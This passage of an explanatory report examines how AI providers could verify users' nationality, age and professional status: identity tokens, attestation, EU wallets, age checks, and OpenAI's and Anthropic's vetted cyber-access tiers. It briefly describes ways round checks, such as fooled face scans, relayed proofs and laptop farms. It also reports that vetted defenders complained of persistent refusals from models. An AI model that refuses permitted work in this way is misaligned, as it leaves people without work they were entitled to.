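The firm could add a field about the person to the token. Anthropic's rules can require such a field to have an exact value, and OpenAI lets customers derive new attributes from the fields and match on those. With a provider's cooperation, the field could be used in a check for a restricted model.

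1. An employee signs in to the assistant with her own login.
2. The firm's identity system looks up her personnel record and issues a token for her session, with "US person: true" among its fields.
3. The provider checks the signature, finds the required value, and grants access to the restricted model.
4. The assistant uses that access only for her requests. When one of the six foreign nationals signs in, the field is false and the assistant uses an ordinary model.

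The provider receives one fact about each employee and doesn't see their passports. The German engineer gets the right answer here because her employer knows her status.

But the customer's administrator currently writes both the token and the matching rule. This makes sense for protecting the customer from thieves. To enforce an access rule on the customer, the provider would have to set the condition itself and stop the administrator from removing it.

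Even then, the provider would be trusting the employer. The signature proves that the firm's system issued the statement and that it hasn't been altered since, but whoever administers that system can enter "true" for all forty people. Anthropic warns that federated authentication is only as strong as the system that signs the token. This applies even when the issuer is a well-known company. If the firm uses Microsoft's or Okta's identity service, Microsoft or Okta signs whatever the firm's staff have typed into the employee's record without having seen her green card.

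Phone carriers must get a credential from an outside body before they can sign calls. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can register their own identity system and upload its public keys themselves, so a shell company could vouch for employees who don't exist. A provider would therefore want to verify the business before accepting its tokens.

The field also needs a definition, because "US person: true" would be correct for the Brazilian student under the 2024 cloud proposal and false under the June 2026 order. A safer field would name the regulation it refers to and the date the employer last checked. The field can also become outdated, because the provider reads it only when it exchanges the token, and customers can let an Anthropic access token last up to 24 hours. That delay is harmless for immigration status but could matter on the day someone is dismissed.

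### What hardware and app attestation prove

A signed token can also describe the machine. Many computers have a security chip that holds a secret key. As the computer starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it and records the hash in the chip. When a provider checks the machine, the chip signs these hashes along with a random number from the provider, and the provider compares the hashes with those of approved software. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Some cloud processors can do the same for a single program, even when the provider does not trust the company that owns the server.

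An AI provider could use this to require an approved version of the program between its model and a customer's staff, one that always reads the employee's record and never changes the result. The customer could then no longer tamper with the program unnoticed, but the record would still contain whatever the customer had entered.

App attestation does a similar job for phones. With Apple's App Attest, which Anthropic accepts, the phone creates a key in its secure hardware, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of a particular app on a genuine Apple device. The app then signs its requests with that key. This makes automated abuse more expensive, because someone imitating a thousand users needs real phones rather than just a script. It doesn't help with requests that come from a customer's server. Similar checks on Android can also reject honest people who have replaced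 their phone's operating system, sometimes for privacy.

Neither kind of attestation identifies the user. A laptop produces the same proof when someone controls it from another country. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme in which she kept company laptops running in her home while North Korean workers operated them from abroad. The workers had used stolen American identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. The machines were genuine and connected from American addresses, and the employers believed they had hired Americans, so any of them could have signed "US person: true" in good faith.

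## Digital identity wallets and age checks

When an employer signs "US person: true", an AI provider has only the employer's word for it. A government could sign a similar statement and give it to the person it describes. A digital identity wallet is a phone app that stores such statements, called credentials, and lets the owner show them to a website. The two main examples are the EU Digital Identity Wallet, which every member state must offer, and the mobile driving licence, which about twenty US states and territories issue.

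### From the issuing office to the website

Suppose an AI company is allowed to offer one of its models only to EU citizens, and Inês, who is Portuguese, wants to use it. The steps below follow the *European Digital Identity Wallet Architecture and Reference Framework* (2025), the technical plan for the wallet maintained by the member states and the European Commission.

1. Inês proves her identity to the Portuguese authority, which also checks that her wallet app is genuine and that nobody has revoked it.
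2. Secure hardware creates a pair of keys for her credential and keeps the private one. The authority puts the public key in the credential with her name, date of birth and nationality, and signs it.
3. The company's website asks for her nationality. It sends a certificate that identifies the company, and a random number that it will use only once.
4. The wallet shows Inês who is asking, for which attributes and why. She can approve the whole request or refuse it. To approve, she enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint, which unlocks the private key.
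5. The wallet sends her nationality with the authority's signature, and signs the random number with the private key.
6. The company finds the authority's public key on an official list and checks both signatures. The first shows that the authority issued the credential, and the second shows that the reply came from the hardware that holds her key. Nobody can reuse yesterday's reply, because today's number is different.
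7. The company downloads a status list, a long string of bits in which each credential has its own position, and checks that the authority has not revoked hers. Credentials that last less than 24 hours don't need this step.

The company must register in advance which attributes it will request. The wallet can warn Inês if the company asks for more, though she may approve the request anyway. Even with her approval, the company needs a legal basis under EU data protection law to process her nationality.

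Many phones lack hardware that meets the EU's highest security level, so the framework lets wallets use a remote security module instead. BMI's *Ecosystem Architecture*, a design document from Germany's interior ministry, specifies that the wallet's cryptographic keys are kept on the operator's servers. According to BMI's *Wallet Revocation*, someone who steals the phone needs to get past its lock and know a separate PIN, and the owner can revoke the wallet.

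### Which credentials include nationality

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2977* requires the wallet's identity data to include five facts: nationality, family name, given name, date of birth and place of birth. Country of residence is optional.

| Credential | Nationality | Age |
|---|---|---|
| EU wallet identity data | Mandatory | Full date of birth |
| Mobile driving licence | Optional | Date of birth, often with ready-made answers such as "over 21" |
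| EU age-verification app | Absent | Only whether the user has reached a given age |

So a European wallet could directly answer a question that Anthropic had no way to answer in June 2026. But the answer can be incomplete for people with two passports. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2977* (2026), a draft from February, allows issuers to list several nationalities but does not require it. A German-American's wallet might list only Germany, and a service restricted to Americans would wrongly refuse her. If an issuer doesn't know a value, as may happen with a stateless person's nationality, it can substitute one "appropriate to the situation", which another country's website might not be able to interpret.

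The mobile driving licence follows an international standard, ISO/IEC 18013-5. The EU wallet's identity data must be available in the same format, so a website can read both with much the same software. American licences rarely help establish citizenship, but AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle agencies, has defined an extra field that shows whether the holder has only temporary lawful status in the United States.

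That field would sort the four users from the June 2026 example better than any of the five signals considered there. The German engineer and the Brazilian student have temporary status, while the tourist and the Ohio resident do not. Under the federal REAL ID law, refugees and people with asylum also get ordinary full-term licences, so the field nearly matches the order's definition of a foreign person. But it is useful only on licences that meet the federal standard, and it goes out of date if the student receives a green card before he renews his licence.

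Americans can also make a digital ID from a passport. Apple introduced such an ID in November 2025, mainly for airport checkpoints. For an access rule, it has the same strengths and gaps as the passport.

### How many countries have a working wallet

Member states had until December 24, 2026 to deliver a wallet, 24 months after the first detailed rules entered into force. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had done so. On October 26, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker from the wallet vendor iGrant, still listed three wallets in production, along with eight in public pilots and 22 in closed ones. The tracker covers 37 jurisdictions, some of them outside the EU.

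Even the count of three may be too high. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official responsible for digital policy, said practically no country would meet the deadline and that the Commission was still working on the certification requirements. The two counts may differ because a wallet can be in use before it has its final certificate. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), says three states had applied for official approval by May and expected to publish certified wallets by the end of the year.

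These figures count countries, and there is no good public total of users. Some older national apps are popular, such as Poland's mObywatel, which had more than eight million users in 2025, but a national app does not automatically work with websites elsewhere in the EU. An AI provider in late 2026 therefore has reason to prepare for the wallet but cannot yet use it to check most European customers.

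### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Selective disclosure means proving one fact from a credential without revealing the rest. Today's wallets use hashing much as passport chips do, but they can withhold individual facts. The issuer adds a different random value, called a salt, to each fact, hashes each result and signs the list of hashes. To prove "over 18: true", the wallet sends the signed list, that one fact and its salt. The website hashes the fact and salt together and checks that the result is in the list.

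The salt matters because many facts have few possible values. There are only about 250 country codes, so without a salt a website could hash them all and find a hidden nationality in less than a second.

Selective disclosure can reveal only facts that the issuer has recorded in advance. The EU's list of identity data has a date of birth but no "over 18" field. A shop that relied on this list would receive a customer's full date of birth, unless the member state had added its own "over 18" field or issued a separate proof of age. The list also has no field for "citizen of an EU state", so a Portuguese customer proving EU citizenship would have to reveal her nationality.

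A zero-knowledge proof solves this by proving to the website that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Inês's wallet could prove that an approved authority has signed a credential for her key, and that the country code in it is one of 27, without revealing the code. For age, it could prove that her date of birth was at least 18 years ago.

Roughly, the wallet turns the checks that a website would normally make into many small equations. It fills in the secret values, locks them so they can't be changed, and responds to random tests of whether the equations hold. A wallet with a false credential would almost certainly fail these tests, while random masking keeps the responses from revealing the secret values. In 2024, Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google showed that a phone could produce such a proof from a mobile driving licence in about 1.2 seconds.

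### What the issuer and the website can still learn

Websites can track a user even when the wallet hides the user's name. With ordinary selective disclosure, the wallet sends the same signature, hashes and public key each time it uses a credential. Two websites that compare records can therefore link them to the same person, even if each learned only that the person is over 18.

In June 2024 Jan Camenisch, Anja Lehmann, Bart Preneel and other cryptographers criticised the EU's plan for this reason and recommended anonymous credentials, which produce a fresh proof each time they are used. The designers have mainly responded with single-use credentials. In the German design, for instance, the wallet uses one long-lived credential to fetch batches of disposable ones, so it never sends websites the same signature twice.

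This protects Inês from websites that collude with each other, but not from websites that collude with the issuer, because the issuer knows who received each disposable credential and can match a signature to a name. *Digital Wallets Age Verification*, a presentation at the web standards body W3C, also lists collusion and operational complexity as remaining problems. The regulation requires techniques that prevent such linking when a service does not need to identify the user, so the critics have a legal argument as well as a technical one.

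*SoK* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) describes two possible improvements. Issuers could adopt new signature schemes designed for efficient zero-knowledge proofs, or wallets could apply general-purpose proofs to the signatures issuers already use. The second approach needs more computation, but it will probably reach the public first because it doesn't require replacing the certified hardware that holds the keys.

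An even simpler option is an anonymous token, which proves only that an issuer approved somebody. The issuer signs the token without seeing it, using a blind signature. In a toy version, everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33, the issuer's secret exponent is 7, and the public exponent is 3.

1. The phone picks the token 5 and the disguise 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
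2. The issuer confirms that the user is an adult and signs by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28.
3. The phone divides 28 by its disguise, 2, and gets the finished signature, 14.
4. The website receives 5 and 14. It computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the website has seen 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they can't match the two pairs, because a different disguise would have turned another user's token into the same 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. Apple devices already use tokens of this kind to show websites that the device is genuine without identifying its owner.

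These methods give users of an AI service only limited privacy. If Inês logs in to an account, the provider can link all her conversations, even if she proved her citizenship anonymously. If she didn't have to log in, the provider could not make the kind of comparisons between accounts that exposed the 24,000 accounts Anthropic traced to Chinese laboratories. A reasonable compromise would be to accept an anonymous proof when she opens the account and then treat the account as a pseudonym. The provider could see the account's activity and close the account, but would not learn her name from the proof.

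### Age checks as a mass test

Age is the first attribute many ordinary websites have had to check for large numbers of people. Since July 25, 2025, British law has required pornography sites, and some other services that carry material harmful to children, to use "highly effective" age checks. Users can show an ID, let software estimate their age from a selfie, or confirm their age through a bank, credit card or phone carrier.

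The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, estimated that the rules led to about five million extra checks a day in the first days. This shows that checks can run on a national scale, but not how many users began one and gave up. Lost traffic is a rough indication of that number. Similarweb, which estimates website visits, found that Pornhub's British traffic fell by 47% between July 24 and August 8. This figure doesn't distinguish visitors who stopped from those who went to sites that ignored the law or used a VPN and appeared to be abroad.

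Ofcom, the British regulator, estimated that VPN apps had about 650,000 daily users before the rules, more than 1.4 million in mid-August and about 900,000 in November. By November, about a third of the initial increase remained. Proton, a VPN company, had reported that hourly sign-ups rose by more than 1,400%, but that was a brief jump from a low starting point. Neither set of figures measures how many of the new users were children, and many were probably adults who didn't want to show a pornography site their face or ID.

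Face-based checks had a different problem. Within days, users passed Discord's check with the face of a video-game character, and journalists at The Verge did the same. The checks also misjudge honest users, because a face indicates age only roughly. In NIST's 2024 tests of age-estimation software, the average error on one large set of photographs was about three years. Services allow for this by setting the threshold well above 18. A service that accepts only faces that look at least 25 will stop most 17-year-olds, but it will also ask many 20-year-olds for other proof of age.

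The EU has tried to avoid these problems with an age app that has only a small part of the wallet's functions. A user proves their age once, for example through a banking app or in person at a counter, and the app then shares only whether they have reached a given age. The European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* says that services will not receive a name or date of birth and cannot use the app to link someone's visits. The app added zero-knowledge proofs on Android in January 2026 and on iPhones in July, according to the Commission's *EU Age Verification Solution*.

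Public evidence about the app mostly covers its design and security, so its completion and error rates can't yet be compared with those of the British checks. Amprazis (2026), in *Επαλήθευση ηλικίας στην ΕΕ*, reported in August that a security researcher claimed to have bypassed the app twice. A bypass need not break the cryptography, because a zero-knowledge proof can be sound even if the app that produces it lets the wrong person use the phone. In April, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had presented the app's open source code as a reason to trust it, since anyone can check it. Open code helps researchers find faults, but users benefit only once the Commission and the member states fix them.

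The EU's age-verification app may soon have far more users because the EU plans to ban children under 13 from social media and use the app to enforce the ban (CNA, *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work*, 2026). Burt (2026) reports in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* that the proposed KIDS Act would also extend age checks to AI services, with the EU wallet as the long-term method.

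### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day it is used, patterns of use and the age the user gave. If the user is classified as probably under 18, or the result is inconclusive, ChatGPT applies its restrictions for teenagers. Adults can have the restrictions removed by verifying their age with a selfie or an ID.

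With age prediction, most adults never have to prove their age, and nobody needs a government credential. Prediction also continues after enrolment. If a father proves his age and then gives his daughter the password, the earlier credential check won't detect the change, but the prediction software may reclassify the account based on her questions about homework.

Age prediction can be wrong even when nobody cheats. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, an error that would give them the adult version. A valid credential would rarely have the wrong birthday, though a child could still borrow one. Prediction also requires OpenAI to analyse a person's behaviour over time, whereas a wallet can supply a single fact about age and no behavioural data.

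Prediction works better for age than for nationality because age affects what people ask about and when they are awake, while a Canadian and an American may use a model in the same way. Errors about age also do less harm. If OpenAI mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult can still use a restricted ChatGPT while appealing, but someone whom a provider wrongly classified as foreign under an order like Lutnick's would lose access to the model altogether.

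### Lent phones, relayed proofs and servers

The signed reply in step 5 shows that somebody unlocked Inês's private key. The website relies on the wallet to have authenticated her, and it can't tell if she unlocked the phone and passed it to a friend. The framework suggests that a website could compare the portrait in the credential with a new selfie. The February draft would make this possible for every user by making the portrait mandatory. However, the website would then need defences against deepfakes, and it would receive an image of the user's face even if it needed to verify only one fact.

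Relaying is harder to stop. A helper in Lisbon could receive a website's request from a stranger in Shanghai, approve it and send back the reply. The random number does not prevent this, because it blocks old replies and the helper's reply is new. Browsers can require the phone to be close to the computer that displays the request, which would block a simple relay. It would not block a stranger who controls a computer in the helper's home, as the North Korean workers did.

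Strong privacy makes it harder to detect people who are paid to pass checks for others. A website can notice if one passport has verified 500 accounts. If each proof is anonymous and unlinkable, 500 proofs from the same helper look like proofs from 500 people. Issuers can limit this by giving each person a fixed number of disposable tokens. With 30 tokens a month, a helper could serve at most 30 strangers a month, but an honest user who visits 31 services would also run out.

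Many people can't get a digital identity wallet. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have papers but no suitable phone, or live in a country that issues no digital credential. EU law makes the wallet voluntary and requires services to keep other ways of identifying people, so a provider would still need something like document and selfie checks.

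Wallets also fit poorly with the way businesses use AI. The framework requires the user's approval every time a wallet presents an attribute, and a server running overnight can't get that approval. A wallet could support the hour-long approvals suggested earlier for payment-style checks, because the framework allows its signed reply to include transaction details. However, existing standards don't define how a wallet should display or process those details.

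At the forty-person engineering firm, each employee could give such an approval when they start work, and the provider would no longer have to rely on the employer to state their nationality. But the provider would need to accept several kinds of credential from one office. The German engineer might have a European wallet, her American colleagues might have mobile driving licences that don't record citizenship, and some of the staff would probably have neither.

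## Restricted cybersecurity access and professional credentials

A digital wallet can show someone's nationality or age because a government records both. Very few governments record who works in computer security, but OpenAI and Anthropic now let vetted security professionals use their models for tasks the companies block for everyone else.

Both companies block much of this work because the same answer can help one person repair a system and another break into it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a careful programmer or an attacker. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to relax the restrictions for vetted users. The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August. Anthropic has offered vetted access since April through Project Glasswing,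 which organisations join by invitation, and the Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications. It divided the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers on October 6, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains.

### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI restricts cyber work by training each model to refuse some requests and using separate screening software to block others. When OpenAI launched Blue, it removed the screening from its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but left the model's trained refusals in place. Red also includes models that OpenAI has trained to refuse fewer requests.

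This makes a large difference for the most sensitive requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of such requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model in Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test, which measured how often a model would respond, not how good its answers were. Blue is also meant for other work, so it can still be useful despite its low score here.

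| Tier | Who may join | Main evidence | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults, companies, governments | Photo ID and a hardware key for individuals, a business check for companies | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Business check, separate approval, stricter account controls | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), exploit development |
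| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Photo ID, plus registration details for organisations, and a description of the work | Much the same as Blue |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | The same, plus proof of an established testing team | Much the same as Red |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | The same, plus authority to test critical systems | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
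| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Anthropic's security criteria | Claude Mythos models with fewer safeguards |

OpenAI and Anthropic decide on applications themselves, though Anthropic reviews Specialized Access with the US government. The companies also differ in which models they include. According to OpenAI, Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models, which require Red. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, needs further approval even with Red. Anthropic includes its newest Mythos model in every tier, so an independent researcher can get relaxed safeguards on Anthropic's latest models but only on OpenAI's older ones.

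Approved users still face limits. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic's biology safeguards also remain in place. OpenAI forbids testing a system without its owner's permission, and its software may still block approved users' requests that look dangerous.

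Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse, and by default its staff may review conversations that its software flags. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can avoid retention for internal work. OpenAI keeps retention separate from Daybreak approval. A customer that uses GPT-6 Cyber through the API without retention generally has to set up Private Safety Processing as an alternative.

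*Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the trade publication LeMagIT, describes Anthropic's programme as an exchange in which specialists accept more surveillance and get models without filters, although some filters remain. The surveillance creates a risk for specialists, because a tester's prompts may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet, and an attacker who stole the provider's copy of those prompts would learn about the flaws.

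### Project Glasswing and access to results

Anthropic started Glasswing with about 50 organisations and then expanded it to about 200, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). The new partners operate in more than 15 countries. By Anthropic's count, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time of the expansion. Anthropic would not name the new partners, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether it chose them consistently.

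Anthropic argued that selected defenders needed a head start, because it expected rivals to build similar models within six to twelve months. Organisations outside the programme depended on those inside it. For example, large US banks passed what they learned to smaller banks without access. Anthropic's rules at first kept findings within the programme but later let partners share them with regulators, software maintainers and the public. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Glasswing members move to Specialized Access and need no new approval for current models.

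Anthropic also shares some of the benefit without vetting each user so closely. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users instruct a model directly. In Anthropic's Claude Security product, a business customer selects a code repository for Mythos to scan and gets a list of flaws with suggested fixes, without ever writing a prompt for Mythos.

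With this design, whether the customer owns the code matters more than their profession, since a list of flaws in someone else's program could help an attacker. Ownership is often easier to check than profession, because a repository records who may change it. Anthropic (2026) also offers free scans to open-source projects, whose volunteer maintainers would often struggle to prove they are security professionals.

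### One approved request

Suppose a bank with an eight-person security team wants to use Daybreak Red through the API. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* and its related help pages describe roughly this sequence.

1. The bank applies, and Persona checks the business. OpenAI then decides which tier and models the bank may use.
2. Daybreak starts switched off. An owner of the bank's API organisation turns on Red for one project, a separate area with its own keys that the bank uses only for internal work.
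3. An engineer's program sends a request with that project's key. The request names an approved model and sets a field called "access_programs.cyber" to "daybreak_red".
4. If the model is GPT-6 Cyber, the request must normally also come from a network address on an approved list.
5. The model answers under relaxed safeguards, unless it refuses or OpenAI's software blocks the request.

If the engineer leaves out the field in step 3, OpenAI's newer general models apply their ordinary safeguards. This is a sensible default, because a program that summarises the team's meetings doesn't need relaxed ones. But the field only records what the sender asked for, and the eight engineers still share the project's key.

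Anthropic is stricter about API keys. A workspace in its developer console can use Red Team Access only if API keys are turned off, so programs have to use the short-lived tokens described earlier. Defense Access will have the same rule from December 15, 2026, and until then its keys must expire within seven days. Anthropic also counts the people in each approved workspace. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 people, every workspace loses the relaxed safeguards until the number comes down. The limit prevents a company from adding hundreds of outsiders, though colleagues can still share a login.

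On Anthropic's cheaper Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user. If the forty-person engineering firm joined on a Team plan because two employees handle security, the other thirty-eight would get relaxed safeguards too. Larger customers on the Enterprise plan can limit access to particular roles.

### What the hardware key proves

Individual Daybreak members sign in to ChatGPT with a passkey, a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. Many people keep passkeys on a phone or in a password manager, which may copy them to other devices. Since September 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to keep at least one passkey on a separate physical device, usually a small USB key, though existing members had until October 1 to comply. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) had set a June 1 deadline for stronger sign-in but would have accepted passkeys stored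 in software.

When a member registers the device, it sends OpenAI a signed statement of its model, which lets OpenAI confirm that the private key can't be copied off the device. At each login, the device signs a new random number, as a wallet does, and the signature works only for OpenAI's real website.

A successful login is strong evidence that somebody had the registered device, but it doesn't show who that was or what they planned to do. It also doesn't rule out malicious software on the member's computer using the open session after login.

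The requirement is still worthwhile, because an account with relaxed safeguards is valuable to thieves. But a member who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI disables recovery by email and text message for these accounts and its support staff can't restore them by hand. Organisations have an easier alternative, since OpenAI accepts their statement that their own login system resists phishing.

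### What counts as a security professional

In medicine, by comparison, Britain's General Medical Council publishes a free, official register that shows whether a doctor currently has a licence to practise. A provider could look up a doctor in seconds and see whether the council had suspended her. As with a company register, the provider would still have to verify that the entry matches the applicant.

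Registers can also contain false entries. Zholia Alemi used a forged degree to register in Britain, worked there as a psychiatrist for about two decades, and was jailed in 2023. Even so, the medical register gives a provider one source to consult, and an outside body decides who belongs on it.

Most countries have nothing similar for computer security. Since 2022, Singapore has licensed companies that sell penetration tests, and Ghana began licensing security firms and accrediting individual practitioners in 2023. Britain has a register of chartered security professionals, but joining is voluntary and many capable people never do. A provider with customers around the world therefore has to decide for itself what evidence to accept.

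Anthropic publishes detailed requirements for Red Team Access. A testing firm needs one of the following in its own name:

- authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
- a recent credit in CVE for finding a flaw
- a recognised testing accreditation, such as CREST

A smaller firm without any of these needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A company with its own testing team must document its security programme and show that someone with authority approves each test in advance. It must also provide certificates, public work or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with the issuer and warns that a LinkedIn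 profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

These kinds of evidence differ in what they show. The OSCP, a well-known certificate, requires candidates to break into practice machines over almost 24 hours and then write a report. It is good evidence of skill on the day of the exam, but a skilled criminal could pass too. An audit of a company's security controls provides little information about the people on its testing team. A CVE credit shows that someone found a real flaw that then entered the public catalogue, and getting one can be free. It is probably weaker evidence of human skill than it used to be, now that models find so many flaws.

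Professional credentials do not show what an applicant will do next. In December 2025, two Americans, a former incident response manager and a former ransomware negotiator, pleaded guilty over ransomware attacks. Their employment records would have been accurate. Anthropic asks organisations to confirm that they run background checks on people who will use Red Team Access, but neither man's employer had detected the crimes in advance.

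In practice, Anthropic's Red Team rules define a professional mainly as a member of an established organisation's testing team. Suppose Wanjiru, an independent researcher in Nairobi, has spent ten years finding security flaws and reporting them to companies for rewards. She can apply for Defense Access but not for Red Team Access. A graduate who joined a London bank's testing team last month could use Red Team Access if the bank had approval and its administrator added him. The rule doesn't test experience, but it is reasonable if Anthropic wants an employer that can supervise users and answer for them.

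OpenAI publishes much less about how it chooses applicants. It may ask about an organisation's security capabilities, planned work and identity, and it considers risk and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. Applicants can't easily tell in advance whether they qualify, but criteria like these are harder to satisfy by buying a certificate.

Approval as a professional may also not cover work for clients. Anthropic's tiers cover work on an organisation's own systems and independent research that follows a reward programme's rules. A testing firm needs separate approval for each service it sells. OpenAI lets members test other people's systems with explicit permission, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services", and it directs providers of those services to a partner programme.

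### How DNA companies check their customers

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem, because researchers need fragments of dangerous viruses to develop vaccines, but someone else might want to build the virus. The US health department's voluntary 2023 guidance recommends that companies compare each ordered sequence with known sequences of concern and confirm who the customer is. If a sequence raises concern, the guidance also recommends asking for evidence that the customer's institution and intended use are legitimate, such as published research, an employer's confirmation or the name of the laboratory's biosafety officer.

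The DNA company can make this work partly because manufacturing takes days, which gives an employee time to call the university before anything is sent. The company also ships to a physical address and can decline to ship to a private home. An AI provider has to answer within seconds, and the user can receive the answer anywhere.

The customer check also depends on noticing the dangerous order, because a supplier's staff have no reason to ask why a customer wants a sequence if their software doesn't recognise it. In a test reported in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, and 36 shipped them.

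AI companies check institutions in advance, so they depend less on catching each dangerous request. But they also approve a broad range of work, whereas a DNA company approves a single order. Requiring a separate explanation for each unusually dangerous project would be closer to DNA screening. Anthropic partly does this for Specialized Access, where applicants must show what they can't do with Red Team Access. Requiring the same for every malware sample would make the programmes useless during an attack, when a security team may have minutes to respond.

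### Approvals, complaints and people left out

Neither company appears to publish how many applicants it rejects. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a secondhand summary of an OpenAI announcement, mentions expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Without the number of applicants, these figures don't show how hard it is to get access.

Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though it says high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. It has no target for Specialized Access, and OpenAI doesn't promise a response time. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days with better evidence, and gives applicants waiting for a higher tier any lower tier they qualify for. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt at verification, but says its support staff can't explain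 the checks behind a decision or overturn it. They can't overturn its ordinary ID check decisions either. By comparison, doctors can appeal if the General Medical Council refuses to register them.

After correcting a technical problem in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue members, whom it had already approved. It told them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. OpenAI apologised and called this "our error", but didn't say how many people were affected.

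Complaints about refusals led to some of the recent changes. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Even researchers OpenAI had vetted to use GPT-5.5-Cyber complained of persistent refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's test. Its successor completed 95.0%, which OpenAI presented as a response to those researchers' complaints. Independent researchers gain little from the improvement because they can't apply for Red, though OpenAI says it has made exceptions for a few individuals.

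People outside rich countries face further obstacles, although nobody seems to have published approval rates by country. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region, but its help pages don't list the regions. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reports that OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and whether a government could force the organisation to hand over access. It doesn't offer Claude in Ethiopia, so security staff at a hospital in Addis Ababa can't apply, whatever their qualifications.

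Wanjiru would also have to pay for a subscription to use either programme, and for a hardware key to use OpenAI's. Yubico (2026), which makes such keys, has extended its discounted bundle for OpenAI users to ten more countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico. OpenAI accepts other compatible brands. Certificates are a bigger expense, with the OSCP course and exam costing more than $1,600, or several months' pay for many people in Kenya. Defense Access doesn't require certificates, but a small Nairobi firm applying for Red Team Access would need two certified testers if it lacked the stronger proofs.

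OpenAI and Anthropic both offer credits that reduce the cost of using their models. Anthropic has a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI warns that applying for credits doesn't guarantee access to a model.

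Platforms such as HackerOne, which run bug bounty programmes for companies, may already have better evidence about independent researchers. They have records of which reports the companies accepted and whether the researcher broke any rules. Anthropic accepts links to public profiles on such platforms. If a platform also signed a statement of Wanjiru's record and tied it to her verified identity, a provider could consider ten years of her conduct without requiring her to have an employer.

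## Requests and the intent behind them

A bug bounty record like Wanjiru's is good evidence of skill, but criminals can earn one too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they were extorting. If the claim is true, a bounty platform could have signed an accurate statement recording both payments. The statement would not have helped a provider decide whether to answer the attacker's next request, because that depends on what the attacker intended to do with the answer.

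Intent is harder to establish than nationality, ownership or age because no issuer can vouch for it. A bank can confirm that it hired someone to test its systems, but it doesn't know what she will ask a model at home. Intent can also change from one request to the next, while most jobs last for months. The same request, such as one to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code, can serve defence or attack, so software can't always tell which is intended from the text alone.

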